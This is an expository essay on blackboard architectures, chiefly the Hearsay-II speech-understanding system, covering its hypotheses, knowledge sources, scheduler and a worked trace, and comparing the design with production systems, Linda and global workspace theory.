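# Blackboard architectures in AI: how they worked, and whether they suit language-model agents that maintain beliefs

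## Speech understanding and the idea of a shared blackboard

In a blackboard system, several independent programs solve a problem together by reading and writing partial answers on a shared data structure, the blackboard. The programs never call one another. A separate part of the system inspects the blackboard and picks which program runs next. Researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University developed the design in the 1970s for Hearsay-II, which tried to work out the meaning of spoken sentences, and other groups soon applied it to sonar, planning and other tasks.

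Language-model agents have brought the blackboard design back into discussion. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A language-model agent uses such a model to choose actions step by step, with the help of tools such as web search and notes it stores along the way. Over a long task, the agent has to act on beliefs formed from evidence that is partial and sometimes wrong. The builders of Hearsay-II faced the same difficulty, and they could measure how well the system handled it by checking whether it recovered the meaning of each sentence.

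### Why connected speech is hard

Connected speech is ordinary talk, in which words run into one another without pauses. A speaker starts with an intention, puts it into grammatical order, picks words and moves tongue and lips to produce a sound wave. Understanding speech means working back from the sound to the intention. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980), a long account by the system's designers, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, traces the difficulty to errors at both ends of this process. Speakers choose odd words, bend the grammar, articulate carelessly, pause and repeat themselves, and the room and microphone add noise. The recorded sound therefore differs from what an ideal speaker in a silent room would have produced.

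The listener adds errors too. A program does so because its rules about how people pronounce words and build sentences are incomplete and imprecise. It has to apply these rules to get from sound to syllable, from syllable to word and from word to phrase, and they would give some wrong answers even on a clean recording.

Erman and colleagues give the example of a program that cannot decide whether one stretch of sound was "till" or "tell", or whether a later one was "rings" or "brings". With "Bob" in between, it has four candidate phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings". Doubt about the sounds causes doubt about the syllables, and then about the words, the phrases and the meaning. Two candidates in each of ten positions make 1,024 possible sentences, and a program starts with far more than two per position, since nearly every word in the vocabulary is a plausible candidate for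 any given stretch of sound.

The designers used the word "hypothesis" for a partial interpretation that the program had constructed. One hypothesis might be that the speaker said "tell" during a certain fraction of a second, and another that the speaker said "tell Bob rings" over a longer stretch. The program can keep several hypotheses about the same stretch while it looks for evidence to decide between them.

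Working with partial answers is what makes the search manageable. A partial answer stands for every complete sentence that contains it, so a program that rejects "till" in one of those ten positions has disposed of 512 sentences without looking at any of them. Evidence in one place also bears on its neighbours. If the program has ruled out every noun and every adjective at some point in the sentence, Erman and colleagues point out, it can also rule out adjectives just before that point, because an adjective normally leads to a noun or another adjective. (Normally. "Bob is happy today" breaks the rule, which makes it a fair specimen of the imperfect theories that the program has to work with.)

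A speech-understanding program could be built as a pipeline that turns sound into syllables, syllables into words, and words into phrases, with each stage passing its best answer to the next. A wrong syllable at the start would then ruin everything after it, because no later stage can send the work back. Erman and colleagues remark that although the stages look like a sequence, neither speaking nor listening necessarily goes through them in that order. A confidently identified word can help settle a doubtful word beside it, and a phrase that parses well is a reason to go back for a syllable the program missed.

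They set three conditions for a program that builds up hypotheses in this way. Some sequence of its available steps must lead to the correct interpretation. Its scoring must rate the correct interpretation above all the other complete interpretations it produces. The search must stay within fixed limits on time and memory. These conditions are hard to meet together, because a program that keeps more alternatives is less likely to discard the right one but more likely to run out of time.

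### The 1971 programme and Hearsay-I

In 1971 a group of scientists recommended a five-year research programme on connected speech, which the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), then sponsored. Raj Reddy worked on both Hearsay-I and Hearsay-II, and his retrospective, *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, lists the group's specific targets. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a grammar suited to one restricted task. It had to make semantic errors less than 10 percent of the time and run at "a few times real-time" on a machine that executed 100 million instructions per second. Reddy converts the speed target into about 300 million instructions, or three seconds of computing, for each second of speech.

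A semantic error is an error about what the speaker meant. A program that hears "a" for "the" but still retrieves the right document has not made one. This measure suits a research programme on speech understanding, whereas a dictation machine would need to get every word right.

Almost nobody had experience with connected speech at the time. Reddy counts ten to fifteen design decisions, each with three to ten workable options, and estimates between a million and a hundred million possible systems. The options interact, so a designer can judge one only within a complete working system. The Carnegie-Mellon group therefore built a series of complete systems that it expected to throw away. In each one, the group deliberately neglected some parts of the problem to learn about the others.

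Hearsay-I, which the group demonstrated in June 1972, was the earliest of these. It had three modules, one each for the sounds of speech, grammar and meaning. They worked by hypothesis and test, communicating through a global database that Reddy's account already calls a blackboard. One task was chess, where the meaning module could use the board position to reject partial interpretations that made no sense in the game. The modules ran in step, and the search always extended the most promising partial sentence.

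Over a wide range of tasks, Hearsay-I got 69 percent of sentences and 45 percent of words wrong, on test utterances that averaged fewer than four words. It did respectably on the chess task, for which the group had trained it carefully, getting 21 percent of sentences and 7 percent of words wrong. It used at most 15 million instructions per second of speech, a small part of what the 1971 targets allowed. Reddy later thought that the organisation of Hearsay-I would have been adequate to meet the targets if it had had the better knowledge of speech sounds that the group had by the end of the programme. If he was right, the weak part of Hearsay-I was its knowledge of speech sounds, and meeting the targets did not strictly require a new architecture.

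The group built one anyway because, when work on Hearsay-II began in 1973, Erman and colleagues recall, they expected to need kinds of knowledge, and ways of combining them, that they could not foresee. So they first designed a general framework in which they could assemble and compare many different speech systems. Two people wrote the first version in four months. The modules would no longer run in step; each would become active when the blackboard held something it could use. The blackboard now had an explicit structure of separate levels, each holding one kind of description, such as syllables, words or phrases.

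The failure of the first complete set of modules tested the framework. In January 1976 that set made errors in more than 90 percent of sentences, with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By September the group had replaced it with a substantially different set, which interpreted about 90 percent of test sentences correctly with the full 1,000 words. Erman and colleagues take the speed of that recovery as some evidence that the framework was worthwhile. The evidence is suggestive, but nobody built the same two systems without the framework for comparison, and the programmers made half a dozen major reimplementations of the framework itself over those three years.

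### Specialists at one blackboard

People who explain the design nearly always use the same analogy. *Blackboard Systems* (Corkill, 1991) describes a group of human specialists sitting beside a large blackboard. Someone writes up the problem and the initial data. The specialists watch the board, and when one of them sees enough to apply her expertise, she adds what she can. Her addition may give another specialist what he needs to contribute. They continue until the board holds a solution that none of them could have produced alone.

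Another common version uses a jigsaw puzzle. Volunteers hold the pieces, and each puts a piece on the board when it fits what is already there. The group could finish the puzzle without speaking, because everything a volunteer needs to know is on the board.

Because the specialists do not talk to each other, they do not need to know who else is in the room, and one can be added or removed without changing the others. Corkill adds that they need not think alike either. In a program, one specialist could be a set of if-then rules and another a neural network. They do need a common notation so that each can read what the others write, and Corkill describes a trade-off between a specialised notation that conveys a great deal to a few of them and a general one that all of them can follow.

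If most of the specialists rush to the board at once, however, they need a way to decide who goes first. Corkill notes that a single piece of chalk would settle this, but would favour the fastest specialist over the most useful one. He therefore adds a manager, who considers what each specialist could contribute, given the current state of the solution.

A blackboard is a shared data structure where a program writes and reads all its partial results. In Hearsay-II, it held hypotheses, each with a numerical credibility rating.

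A knowledge source is an independent program that holds one kind of expertise. Hearsay-II had several, including ones for classifying sounds, recognising words and parsing phrases. Erman and colleagues describe each as a pair made up of a condition, which specifies the situations in which the program can contribute, and an action, which makes the contribution. Having every knowledge source check the blackboard constantly would waste a lot of computing, so each one registers in advance the kinds of change that are relevant to it. When such a change occurs on the blackboard, it triggers the knowledge source, which becomes a candidate for running.

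The control component, or manager, decides which waiting knowledge source runs next. In Hearsay-II it was the scheduler. Corkill insists that it must choose without having the expertise of the knowledge sources, since otherwise a programmer who added a new one would also have to rewrite the manager. It relies on the knowledge sources' rough estimates of how valuable each contribution would be and how many resources it would use.

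These definitions are not based on a formal specification. Corkill thinks this left researchers free to adapt the design to untidy problems, but also confused them about what counted as a blackboard system. Sources even disagree about which system came first. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) and Corkill both name Hearsay-II, while Reddy credits Hearsay-I with both the independent knowledge sources and the blackboard. The disagreement is mostly about the third part, the control component. Hearsay-I had a shared database and separate modules, but its modules ran in step, which left little for a control component to decide.

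### Older versions of the idea

The idea of using specialists is older than Hearsay-I. In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) proposed a machine for recognising patterns that nobody could fully specify in advance, and gave the "speech typewriter" as an example of a device that many people had tried and failed to build. He argued for building machines from many parts that work in parallel, partly because "an assembly of quasi-independent modules" is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all affect one another at once, though he did not promise that his own model could learn to type from hearing speech. Three decades later, Corkill still recommended knowledge sources for much the same reason.

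Selfridge called the modules demons. In the simplified letter-recognition version in Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception, 4e*, a pattern appears at the bottom and feature demons respond to its parts. Above them, cognitive demons listen to particular feature demons, and a decision demon at the top shouts out the model's chosen letter. Loudness expresses confidence. Boeree explains in an introduction to how the mind and brain work that the surer a demon is that the others are calling it, the louder it yells. A shout is thus a number that one module passes to another, and it serves some of the same purpose as the credibility rating in Hearsay-II.

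Unlike the silent specialists, the demons call to each other. A cognitive demon listens to a particular set of feature demons, so a builder who adds a feature demon must also decide which demons will listen to it. A knowledge source in Hearsay-II had no such connections and responded to a kind of entry on the blackboard, regardless of which program had put it there.

The blackboard image was in use by 1962, when Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial-intelligence research, used it in RAND's *Some Problems of Basic Organization in Problem-Solving Programs*. Newell was also the first-listed author of the 1971 report that set the speech programme's targets. Erman and colleagues adapted their diagram of everything that can distort a spoken message from a tutorial he gave a few years later.

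## The blackboard: what is written on it and how it differs from other shared memories

Every entry on Hearsay-II's blackboard was a hypothesis assigned to one level, with the same set of fields as every other, whether it concerned a tenth of a second of noise or a whole sentence. *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving* (Erman and Lesser, 1975) described this format while the Carnegie-Mellon group was still building the system.

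### Levels

The lowest level holds measurements of the sound, such as the energy in several frequency bands every ten milliseconds. The next holds labelled stretches of sound called segments. The 1975 design had eight levels, rising through individual speech sounds, syllables, words and phrases to "concepts" at the top. For September 1976, Erman and colleagues list seven: parameters, segments, syllables, words, word sequences, phrases, and an interface to the collection of computer-science abstracts that the user was searching. The group had dropped two levels for individual speech sounds and added one for word sequences, which are runs of neighbouring words that might be phrases. No theory of speech fixed the list, and Erman and Lesser had expected designers to add a level whenever a new knowledge source needed one.

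Each level has its own set of labels, such as FLYING at the word level and ING at the syllable level. The levels form a loose hierarchy in which a hypothesis typically combines or summarises hypotheses from the level below. For a program that interprets pictures, Erman and Lesser suggest points, line segments, regions and objects as the levels.

Most knowledge sources need to read and write at only one or two levels, which keeps them simple. Levels also speed up searching. When a knowledge source retrieves every vowel between two points in time, the system searches only one level and one stretch of the utterance. The order of the levels is also a rough plan, because the aim is to build a network of links from the sound at the bottom to a meaning at the top. Some levels may stay empty, because a knowledge source can link hypotheses several levels apart when the evidence is good enough.

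### Inside a hypothesis

A hypothesis has a unique name, a level name and a label. In speech it also has a begin time, an end time and a duration, which can be marked as approximate.

In the 1975 design, each hypothesis also has several ratings: one from what the system assumed beforehand, one from evidence at lower levels, one from context at higher levels, and combinations of these. The worked example Erman and colleagues published in 1980 has a single credibility rating from 0 to 100. A separate field condenses the ratings into a word: "unrated", "neutral", "verified", "guaranteed" or "rejected". "Guaranteed" means strongly verified and without a rival. These words are convenient triggers, since a programmer can make a knowledge source a candidate whenever a hypothesis at some level becomes "verified".

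Other fields help the scheduler by recording how much computing the system has already done on the hypothesis and how much more the knowledge sources recommend.

Links connect lower hypotheses to the upper hypotheses they support. With an AND link, the upper hypothesis needs all its supports, while with an OR link any one of them is enough. A SEQUENCE link is an AND link whose supports are ordered, as when three words in a row make a phrase. Each link has a strength, and a negative strength means that one hypothesis counts as evidence against the other. Support can also run downwards, from a phrase to its words.

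This table uses the "till Bob rings" example to show how the records fit together. The times, in hundredths of a second, and the ratings are made up because Erman and colleagues give no figures for the example.

| Hypothesis | Level | Time | Rating | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| till | word | 0–20 | 70 | a syllable |
| tell | word | 0–20 | 75 | a syllable |
| Bob | word | 20–45 | 85 | a syllable |
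| rings | word | 45–90 | 70 | a syllable |
| brings | word | 45–90 | 65 | a syllable |
| till Bob rings | phrase | 0–90 | 75 | till, Bob, rings |
| till Bob brings | phrase | 0–90 | 50 | till, Bob, brings |
| tell Bob rings | phrase | 0–90 | 40 | tell, Bob, rings |
| tell Bob brings | phrase | 0–90 | 35 | tell, Bob, brings |

Five word records serve four phrases. "Bob" is stored once, with a link up to each phrase. If each phrase had its own copies, there would be twelve word records, and a knowledge source with new evidence about "Bob" would have to find and change four of them. With a single record, all four phrases share the new evidence at once. Erman and Lesser say that avoiding such copies was a main reason for the design, because copying multiplies the entries the system has to search.

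Sharing a hypothesis causes a problem when one of its supports fits only some of the phrases above it. English speakers often slur "would you" so that "you" starts with a "j" sound, which makes sense only after a "d". Erman and Lesser show a fragment of blackboard in which "you" has a slurred and an ordinary pronunciation below it and two competing phrase hypotheses above it. The record for "you" contains a connection matrix, a small grid of yes-and-no entries that links the slurred pronunciation to one of the phrases and the ordinary one to both, without a second copy of "you".

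### Why rivals stay on the board

When a knowledge source writes a hypothesis on the blackboard, it records a partial result and sends a message, because the new entry may trigger other knowledge sources. Erman and colleagues describe these as the blackboard's two roles. Since the message is also the record, it has no addressee and remains after a knowledge source reads it. Corkill points out that a contribution may look useless until much later, when work on another part of the problem gives it a context. Because the contribution is still on the blackboard, the system does not have to compute it again. The system can also detect that a promising entry has gone unused and investigate why it did not fit.

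Two hypotheses compete when they give incompatible interpretations of the same portion of the utterance. In the table, "till" competes with both "tell" and "tell Bob rings". "Tell" and "tell Bob rings" cover some of the same time but do not compete, since one supports the other. A program can work out which hypotheses compete from the times and the links.

Hearsay-II kept competing hypotheses because the evidence that would correct a mistake often arrived late and from another level. In the made-up ratings, "tell" scores higher than "till" on sound alone. A program that kept only the higher-rated word at each point would have deleted "till", and with it the phrase that makes the most sense. The links also make mistakes easier to correct. If "till" turns out to be wrong, the system can stop pursuing the two phrases that depend on it and keep its work on "Bob" and "rings". Keeping competing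 hypotheses crowds the board, however, since the word recogniser typically proposed about 50 of the 1,011 words in the vocabulary for each syllable position.

According to Corkill, some blackboard applications keep incompatible alternatives, while others require everything on the blackboard to be consistent. For an agent that has to maintain beliefs when the evidence conflicts, this choice may matter as much as having a blackboard at all.

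### The 1987 definition

By the mid-1980s many programs were being called blackboard systems, and in July 1987 researchers met in Seattle partly to agree on what the term meant. *The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems*, by Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues, reports the consensus of a panel that Nii moderated. The panel considered a blackboard database and knowledge sources essential. It also regarded a "knowledge-oriented selection mechanism", a control component that uses knowledge about the problem, as inherent in the design. The panel expected systems to implement these components differently, especially control.

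The panel's consensus definition leaves out levels, ratings, links and competing hypotheses, so a program with a flat list of facts could meet it. Lalanda later described the design for software engineers in *Two complementary patterns to build multi-expert systems*. That paper names the same three components but includes levels and links in the definition of the blackboard.

Corkill uses the definition to exclude programs whose parts merely share data. His extreme case is a set of routines in FORTRAN, an early programming language, that share data through COMMON, a memory area they can all read and write. Such a program has the database but lacks the selection mechanism. The programmer has usually written the order of the steps into the code, and a change in COMMON does not cause any routine to run. The routines are also usually not independent, because they call one another. The exclusion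 is sensible, since a definition that admitted programs for sharing data would cover almost every large program.

### Neighbouring designs

A production system is harder to distinguish from a blackboard system. It consists of if-then rules that read and write a shared working memory. On each cycle, the system finds the rules whose conditions match the memory and chooses one to fire. It therefore has a database, pieces of knowledge and a selection step, as a blackboard system does. Erman and Lesser wrote that one might think of their design as a production system that runs asynchronously, with a knowledge source's precondition as the "if" and its action as the "then". At the 1987 workshop, the panel on control included the method of OPS, a production-system language, among the options for a blackboard system.

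Corkill distinguishes blackboard systems from production systems by the size of their parts. Rules are not independent in the way that specialists are. If two rules together run a loop, one counting and one stopping, neither can be designed or removed separately. A knowledge source is much larger and can stand alone. Size is a matter of degree, though, so a production system with a few large, self-contained rules would be very close to a blackboard system. The distinction is useful because it protects the independence of the parts.

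In message passing, one program sends data to another. The sender needs the recipient's address, and a program that joins later has missed the earlier messages. Erman and Lesser ruled this out for knowledge sources but left a way around the rule, which they call an "escape mechanism". A knowledge source could attach its own fields to a hypothesis, and two knowledge sources that used the same field name could exchange data through it.

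Linda, a programming language for parallel computers, is the general-purpose tool most similar to a blackboard. Its processes communicate through a "tuple space", a shared collection of ordered lists of values. Gelernter, in *Generative Communication in Linda* (1985), describes tuples as independent entities that exist until a process receives them. Lecture slides called *Blackboard & Related Models for Parallelism* introduce Linda as "a kind of blackboard" and list its operations. A process can add a tuple, or it can read or remove one that matches a pattern, waiting if there is no match.

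Linda's tuple space resembles a blackboard in that writers and readers need not know of one another, and a new tuple can set a waiting process going. But a process that takes a tuple removes it for everyone else, so the tuple space is often more a queue of work than a record of a growing solution. *Linda in Context* (Carriero and Gelernter, 1989) explains that Linda treats processes as black boxes and deals only with how they start and fit together. Linda therefore has no mechanism for weighing one process's likely contribution against another's, and it was never meant to have one. A programmer could build a blackboard system in Linda by storing hypotheses as tuples and writing a scheduler.

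The psychologist Bernard Baars drew on Hearsay in the 1980s to develop global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. It holds that many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and compete for access to a workspace of very small capacity. Whatever gets in is broadcast to all the other processes, and Baars identifies that broadcast with conscious experience. In Hearsay-II, the blackboard could hold thousands of entries at once, including competing hypotheses, and a change triggered only the knowledge sources that had registered for it. In Baars's theory, the competition happens before anything enters the workspace, and the content that wins is supposed to be consistent. Because the competition does the selecting, the theory has no separate manager with a priority list. It therefore doesn't meet the 1987 definition, but that is no objection to it as an account of the brain.

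### Hard cases

Most exclusions come from requiring a selection mechanism, and several programs that their builders called blackboard systems barely have one. CODGER, a system for steering outdoor robots that Anthony Stentz presented at the 1987 workshop, used its blackboard mainly to dispatch messages and synchronise other programs. If that was all it did, it fails the definition that another panel agreed on the same day. AGE, a Stanford toolkit for building blackboard systems, let its users write their own scheduling, but when an event matched several knowledge sources, it ran them in the order their definitions appeared in the program. Rice (1989), in *The Design and Implementation of Poligon, a High-Performance, Concurrent Blackboard System Shell*, nonetheless treats AGE as the standard example.

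The most serious challenge is Rice's own system, Poligon, another Stanford toolkit, which was built for computers with many processors and had no central scheduler. Its designers attached rules to blackboard entries, and a change to an entry triggered the rules that watched it. Rice argues that people think of scheduling as central to blackboard systems although it is "only a product of their implementation, rather than their design". A machine that does one thing at a time needs a scheduler to choose its next step, but on a parallel machine the other processors have to wait while the scheduler chooses. The workshop report includes Poligon in its family tree of blackboard systems, despite the report's own consensus.

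Poligon also shows that a system can look like a blackboard to its programmers while using message passing underneath. Its entries sent messages to one another, but the programming language hid these messages, so a person writing rules saw a blackboard.

Rice is right that specialists can solve a problem through a shared board without a manager, and working applications in Poligon demonstrated it. But he also reports that such a system cannot always apply its best knowledge, and that it may behave unpredictably or never settle on a solution if it drops the strict order of a serial program. Anyone who wants to predict how a program will behave therefore has good reason to ask whether it has a selection mechanism, whatever it is called.

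A wiki edited by volunteers raises the same issue with people instead of programs. The pages are a shared record, the editors are independent specialists, and a notice that a page has changed works as a trigger. Nobody assigns the work, and many people can write at once, whereas Corkill's specialists share a single piece of chalk. By the 1987 definition, a wiki is not a blackboard system. That seems right, though for a narrower reason than the definition suggests. Hearsay-II needed a scheduler because it had far more possible actions than it could run. Volunteers supply their own time, so a bad edit on one page does not use up the effort available for another.

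A wiki article also normally has one current text, so editors who disagree overwrite each other's versions instead of leaving both in view with ratings and evidence. The disagreement may continue until an administrator locks the page, a crude form of control. Wikis, tuple spaces and COMMON areas are all shared stores, meaning any memory that several agents can read and write, whatever its structure and whether or not anything decides who acts next.

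## Knowledge sources, followed through one spoken sentence

Each Hearsay-II knowledge source has two programs, a condition and an action, which the system schedules separately. Knowledge sources don't call each other, so work proceeds through the blackboard, where a change triggers programs that can make further changes and trigger more programs.

### From a change to an action

The knowledge source that proposes words from syllables has registered for new hypotheses at the syllable level. The blackboard monitor, which is part of the framework, checks every change that any source makes. When a new syllable hypothesis appears, the monitor queues the word source's condition program with a pointer to that hypothesis.

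Once it runs, the condition program can search the blackboard for arbitrarily complex configurations of hypotheses. If it finds one, it queues the action program with two descriptions attached. The stimulus frame is the set of hypotheses that met the condition, such as one particular syllable. The response frame is a rough forecast of what the action will write, such as some words covering at least the same stretch of time. The scheduler uses both to estimate how useful the action would be, and runs the waiting program with the highest priority. Once an action program starts, it runs to the end and cannot pause to wait for something to appear on the blackboard.

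Triggers replaced polling, the constant checking that takes more computation with each knowledge source a programmer adds. When triggered, a condition program collects all relevant changes since its last run, so it can handle a burst of twenty new syllables in one run.

In *Hearsay-II*, Erman and Lesser (1978) measured the overhead of this monitoring. Because each change had to be checked against the declared triggers, modifying the blackboard took 12 times as much processing as reading it. But the September 1976 system read the blackboard 29 times for every modification, so the monitoring took only about 4 percent of a run.

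Another consequence was delay, because the queue often held more than 200 programs. By the time an action ran, the hypotheses that triggered it might have changed. In principle, each action should start by checking that the reasons for running it still hold, but the programmers rarely needed this check because the sources mostly added new hypotheses without changing old ones.

The same problem came up inside the larger knowledge sources. *Syntax and Semantics in a Distributed Speech Understanding System* (Hayes-Roth and Mostow, 1976) describes an early version of the knowledge source for grammar and meaning, which held more than 3,000 rules for a vocabulary of 450 words. Testing every rule against the blackboard after each change would have been impractical, so a compiler built a network with one node for each word or type of phrase and stored at that node all the rules that mention it. A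 new or revised hypothesis for "beef" activates only the "beef" node.

Erman and Lesser gave two reasons in 1975 for not letting knowledge sources call each other, as the parts of most programs do. First, a source that calls another has to contain information about it, so nobody can remove or replace the called source without editing the caller. Second, the right moment to run a source may depend on the combined work of several others, in which case none of them alone has the information needed to decide when to call it. A short recorded question shows how the second situation can happen.

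### "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

Erman and colleagues print a trace, lightly tidied for clarity, of Hearsay-II working on this question. The user is searching a collection of abstracts on artificial intelligence and wants to know whether any of the items already listed are by these two authors. The utterance lasts 2.25 seconds and is spoken in a fairly noisy computer room. The trace has 39 steps, each roughly one choice by the scheduler. It omits the condition programs and the rating source, which recalculates credibility ratings immediately after any source creates or changes a hypothesis.

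The early steps work upwards from the sound. One source cuts the recording into segments and scores each against 98 labels for speech sounds. Another finds the centre of each syllable and writes several competing syllable classes there, typically three to eight. These classes are coarse, so one might identify a nasal without distinguishing "m" from "n". The word source then looks up each class in a reversed dictionary, which lists the words containing it, and scores the candidates against the segments. It writes only the better ones on the blackboard and keeps the others in its own memory.

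The word source wrote 90 word hypotheses, of which four were correct: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". The user had spoken six words, and the other two, "any" and "Feigenbaum", were missing. So a program that only chose among these hypotheses could not have recovered the sentence.

Up to this point the sources had run in a fixed order, much like the pipeline that the designers wanted to avoid. The designers had tried a freer order in earlier versions but dropped it because ratings at the lower levels were too unreliable to guide a selective search. Even the ratings of single words were unreliable, so the next source looked for short sequences of words. It checked that the words were next to each other in time and that the grammar allowed each word to follow the one before it, using a table of every ordered pair in the 1,011-word vocabulary. The grammar allows only 1.7 percent of these pairs.

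It wrote four fragments. "Are", at the start of the utterance, had a credibility rating of 97 out of 100, and "and Feldman", at the end, had 90. The speaker had not said the other two, "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). Because the table covers only pairs, a parsing source then checked each fragment against the full grammar. All four passed, which shows that grammar rules out few errors in fragments this short.

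Three knowledge sources then took turns lengthening the phrases. A predictor listed every word that the grammar allowed next to a phrase. A verifier tested those words against the sound. A joiner attached the matching words to the phrase and wrote the longer phrase on the blackboard.

The grammar allows 292 words after "are". The verifier rejected 277 of them because they matched the sound poorly, leaving 15. The highest-rated of these, "Reddy" at 85, was wrong. The vocabulary included many researchers' surnames because the collection was about artificial intelligence. The right word, "any", had a rating of 65, and "Hugh" and "you" had 55 each. The joiner wrote "are Reddy" with a rating of 91 and "are any" with 86.

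The scheduler left both phrases for the time being and switched to the other end of the sentence. The predictor listed 100 words that could come before "and Feldman", and the verifier rejected 76. "Feigenbaum" had the highest rating, 80, followed by "Weizenbaum" and "Ullman" with 70 each. By working backwards from a word it had already found, the system had recovered one that its first pass missed. "Feigenbaum" had a lower rating than "Reddy", but it covered three times as much of the recording, and the scheduler also took length into account. It kept working on this end for the next several steps.

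This is how the correct sentence grew:

| Step | Phrase | Time (hundredths of a second) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | are | 0–28 | 97 |
| 8 | and Feldman | 145–225 | 90 |
| 13 | are any | 0–49 | 86 |
| 16 | Feigenbaum and Feldman | 72–225 | 85 |
| 18 | by Feigenbaum and Feldman | 52–225 | 84 |
| 25 | any by Feigenbaum and Feldman | 24–225 | 82 |
| 25 | are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman | 0–225 | 85 |

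Steps 17 to 24 were the hard part. Eight words could come before "Feigenbaum and Feldman", and the sound ruled out only "discuss". The joiner tried "by", "about", "cite" and "not", and the four longer phrases had nearly equal ratings of 84, 83, 83 and 83.

The preceding word helped to separate "about", "cite" and "by". Before "about", the grammar allowed only "what", which matched the sound with a rating of 10. Before "cite", the best match was "these", with a rating of 25. Before "by", the grammar allowed ten words, including "any", which was already on the blackboard with a rating of 65 from the work on "are".

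When the joiner put "any" in front of "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", it also found that "any" was the last word of "are any". It checked that the combination was grammatical and merged the two phrases into a complete sentence. This saved several rounds of predicting and verifying. Erman and colleagues report that such mergers happened in about half the runs with this grammar and that about 80 percent of the merged phrases were correct.

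The merger also supports the second reason for not using calls. It was possible only because one chain of work had started from "are" and another from "and Feldman", and both had reached the same word. No source had to coordinate the two chains, because the joiner read what was on the blackboard regardless of which chain had put it there.

At step 25 the system had the right answer, but its method did not guarantee that the first complete sentence would have the highest rating, and the incomplete "are Reddy" was still rated 91. A stopping source ran next. For each remaining fragment, it estimated whether the best words available for the rest of the recording could raise the fragment's rating above 85, and it discarded several dozen fragments whose ratings could not rise that high.

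The system spent the next eleven steps on sentences that the speaker had not said. "Are Reddy cited by" was rated 80, but the only word that could follow was "any", which was rated only 30 against that part of the recording. "Are Hugh" led to "Nagel" at 40, and "are you" led to "regularly" at 25. The high early rating of "are Reddy" had depended on half a second of sound, and the rest of the recording did not support it. Eventually no waiting action had a high enough priority to run, which the designers called stagnation, and the stopping source accepted the sentence found thirteen steps earlier.

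A last source turned the words into a database request to cut the current list down to papers by the two authors.

In this example, two of the six words were missing after the first pass, the correct word "any" started well behind a rival, and four phrases were nearly tied when the system chose the sentence. Each time, evidence from a different source or a different part of the recording resolved the problem. This is one successful example chosen by the designers, so it doesn't show how often the method worked.

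### What independence made possible

Knowledge sources were designed to be independent so that people could write them separately, and this worked well. Over three years the group built about 40 sources. One or two people wrote each one, taking between two months and three years, and a typical source was 30 pages of code. At any time, the equivalent of about eight researchers worked on the sources, while about two programmers maintained the underlying framework. A specialist in speech sounds could work on one source without learning how the parser worked.

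The group could also exchange sources, as it showed by rebuilding nearly the whole set during 1976. After September it replaced the syllable and word sources with a single program that was faster, more accurate and able to handle much larger vocabularies. Researchers could also run only the upper or lower half of the system without changing any of the sources.

Changes of strategy could be just as local. Two of the sources, which the designers called policy sources, proposed nothing about speech. One of them wrote goals on the blackboard that specified how many words the word source should propose, and where. A researcher who wanted the system to work strictly from left to right could change this one source so that it set goals only at the beginning of the utterance.

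### Where it broke down

Some dependence between knowledge sources was unavoidable. If one source writes syllable classes and another looks them up in a dictionary, their programmers must have agreed on the classes. The uniform format for hypotheses covered much of what programmers had to agree on. For the rest, they used an "escape mechanism", an extra field with an agreed name.

The predictor attached to the phrase a compact list of the 292 words that might follow "are". It did not create a hypothesis for each word because creating a hypothesis took a lot of computation, and nearly all of these would have been rejected a moment later. The list went in a field whose name the verifier's programmers knew. The verifier then attached its own list of the words that survived, which triggered the joiner. None of the three sources named another, so they remained anonymous. But no other source could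 have interpreted the fields, so their communication was almost private even though it took place on the shared blackboard.

In another case, one source bypassed the blackboard and read another's private memory. When the verifier tested a predicted word that was not on the blackboard, it looked in the word source's memory, which stored the candidates that source had not selected at first. This was sensible because it avoided repeating work, but a programmer who replaced the word source would have had to consider the verifier as well.

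The goals caused a subtler problem, because the method was designed for sources that make and test hypotheses, while a policy source has to request an action. Erman and Lesser found no natural way to express such a request as a hypothesis. A policy source could write a hypothesis chosen to trigger the right response, but then its programmer had to know which one would work. They proposed a separate kind of blackboard entry for goals, which any capable source could take up, but had not built it when they reported on the project.

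Erman and Lesser conceded in 1978 that "complete independence among KSs [knowledge sources] was not accomplished". The group had come to bundle related sources into modules. A module was usually one programmer's work and held one to four sources that shared code and stored knowledge. In practice, people swapped whole modules rather than individual sources. The parser, the predictor and the joiner belonged to the same module and used the same 3,100-node network representing the grammar.

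#### Private workspaces

Most sources kept their own internal data structures. The word-sequence source had its table of permitted pairs, and the word recogniser had a network of possible pronunciations for each word. The group tried to move some of this internal work onto the blackboard, where other sources could have used it, but Erman and colleagues report that these attempts "either failed completely or caused intolerable performance degradation".

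An early version of the grammar source built its partial analyses of each phrase on the blackboard. A later version built them in a structure designed for parsing and was about a hundred times faster. The January 1976 system also checked predicted words on the blackboard. One source expanded the word into syllables, another expanded the syllables into sounds, and two more matched those sounds to the recording link by link. Checking a single word took between ten and a hundred source runs. The September 1976 verifier did this in one run, using its own structures.

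In the faster version, the verifier discards its detailed working, so it has to repeat the matching each time, and no other source can reuse or check the intermediate steps. If the verifier rejects the correct word, the blackboard shows the rejection but not the reasons.

The general format added overhead because every entry had the full set of fields and every change went through the monitor. Erman and Lesser judged this overhead acceptable for a source that did more than about a tenth of a second of computing each time it ran. The figure applies to a 1970s computer, but the rule of thumb is still useful. The blackboard worked well for bringing together fairly large pieces of work and poorly for doing small ones.

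#### The price of assuming nothing

A simulation of Hearsay-II on a computer with many processors gave the clearest measure of the overhead of strict independence. Because a source that assumes nothing about the others cannot rule out that one of them will change an entry it is using, the researchers made each source lock the parts of the blackboard it was working on. With the locks, the system ran only four to six times as fast as on one processor, and the locking added 50 to 100 percent to the computing.

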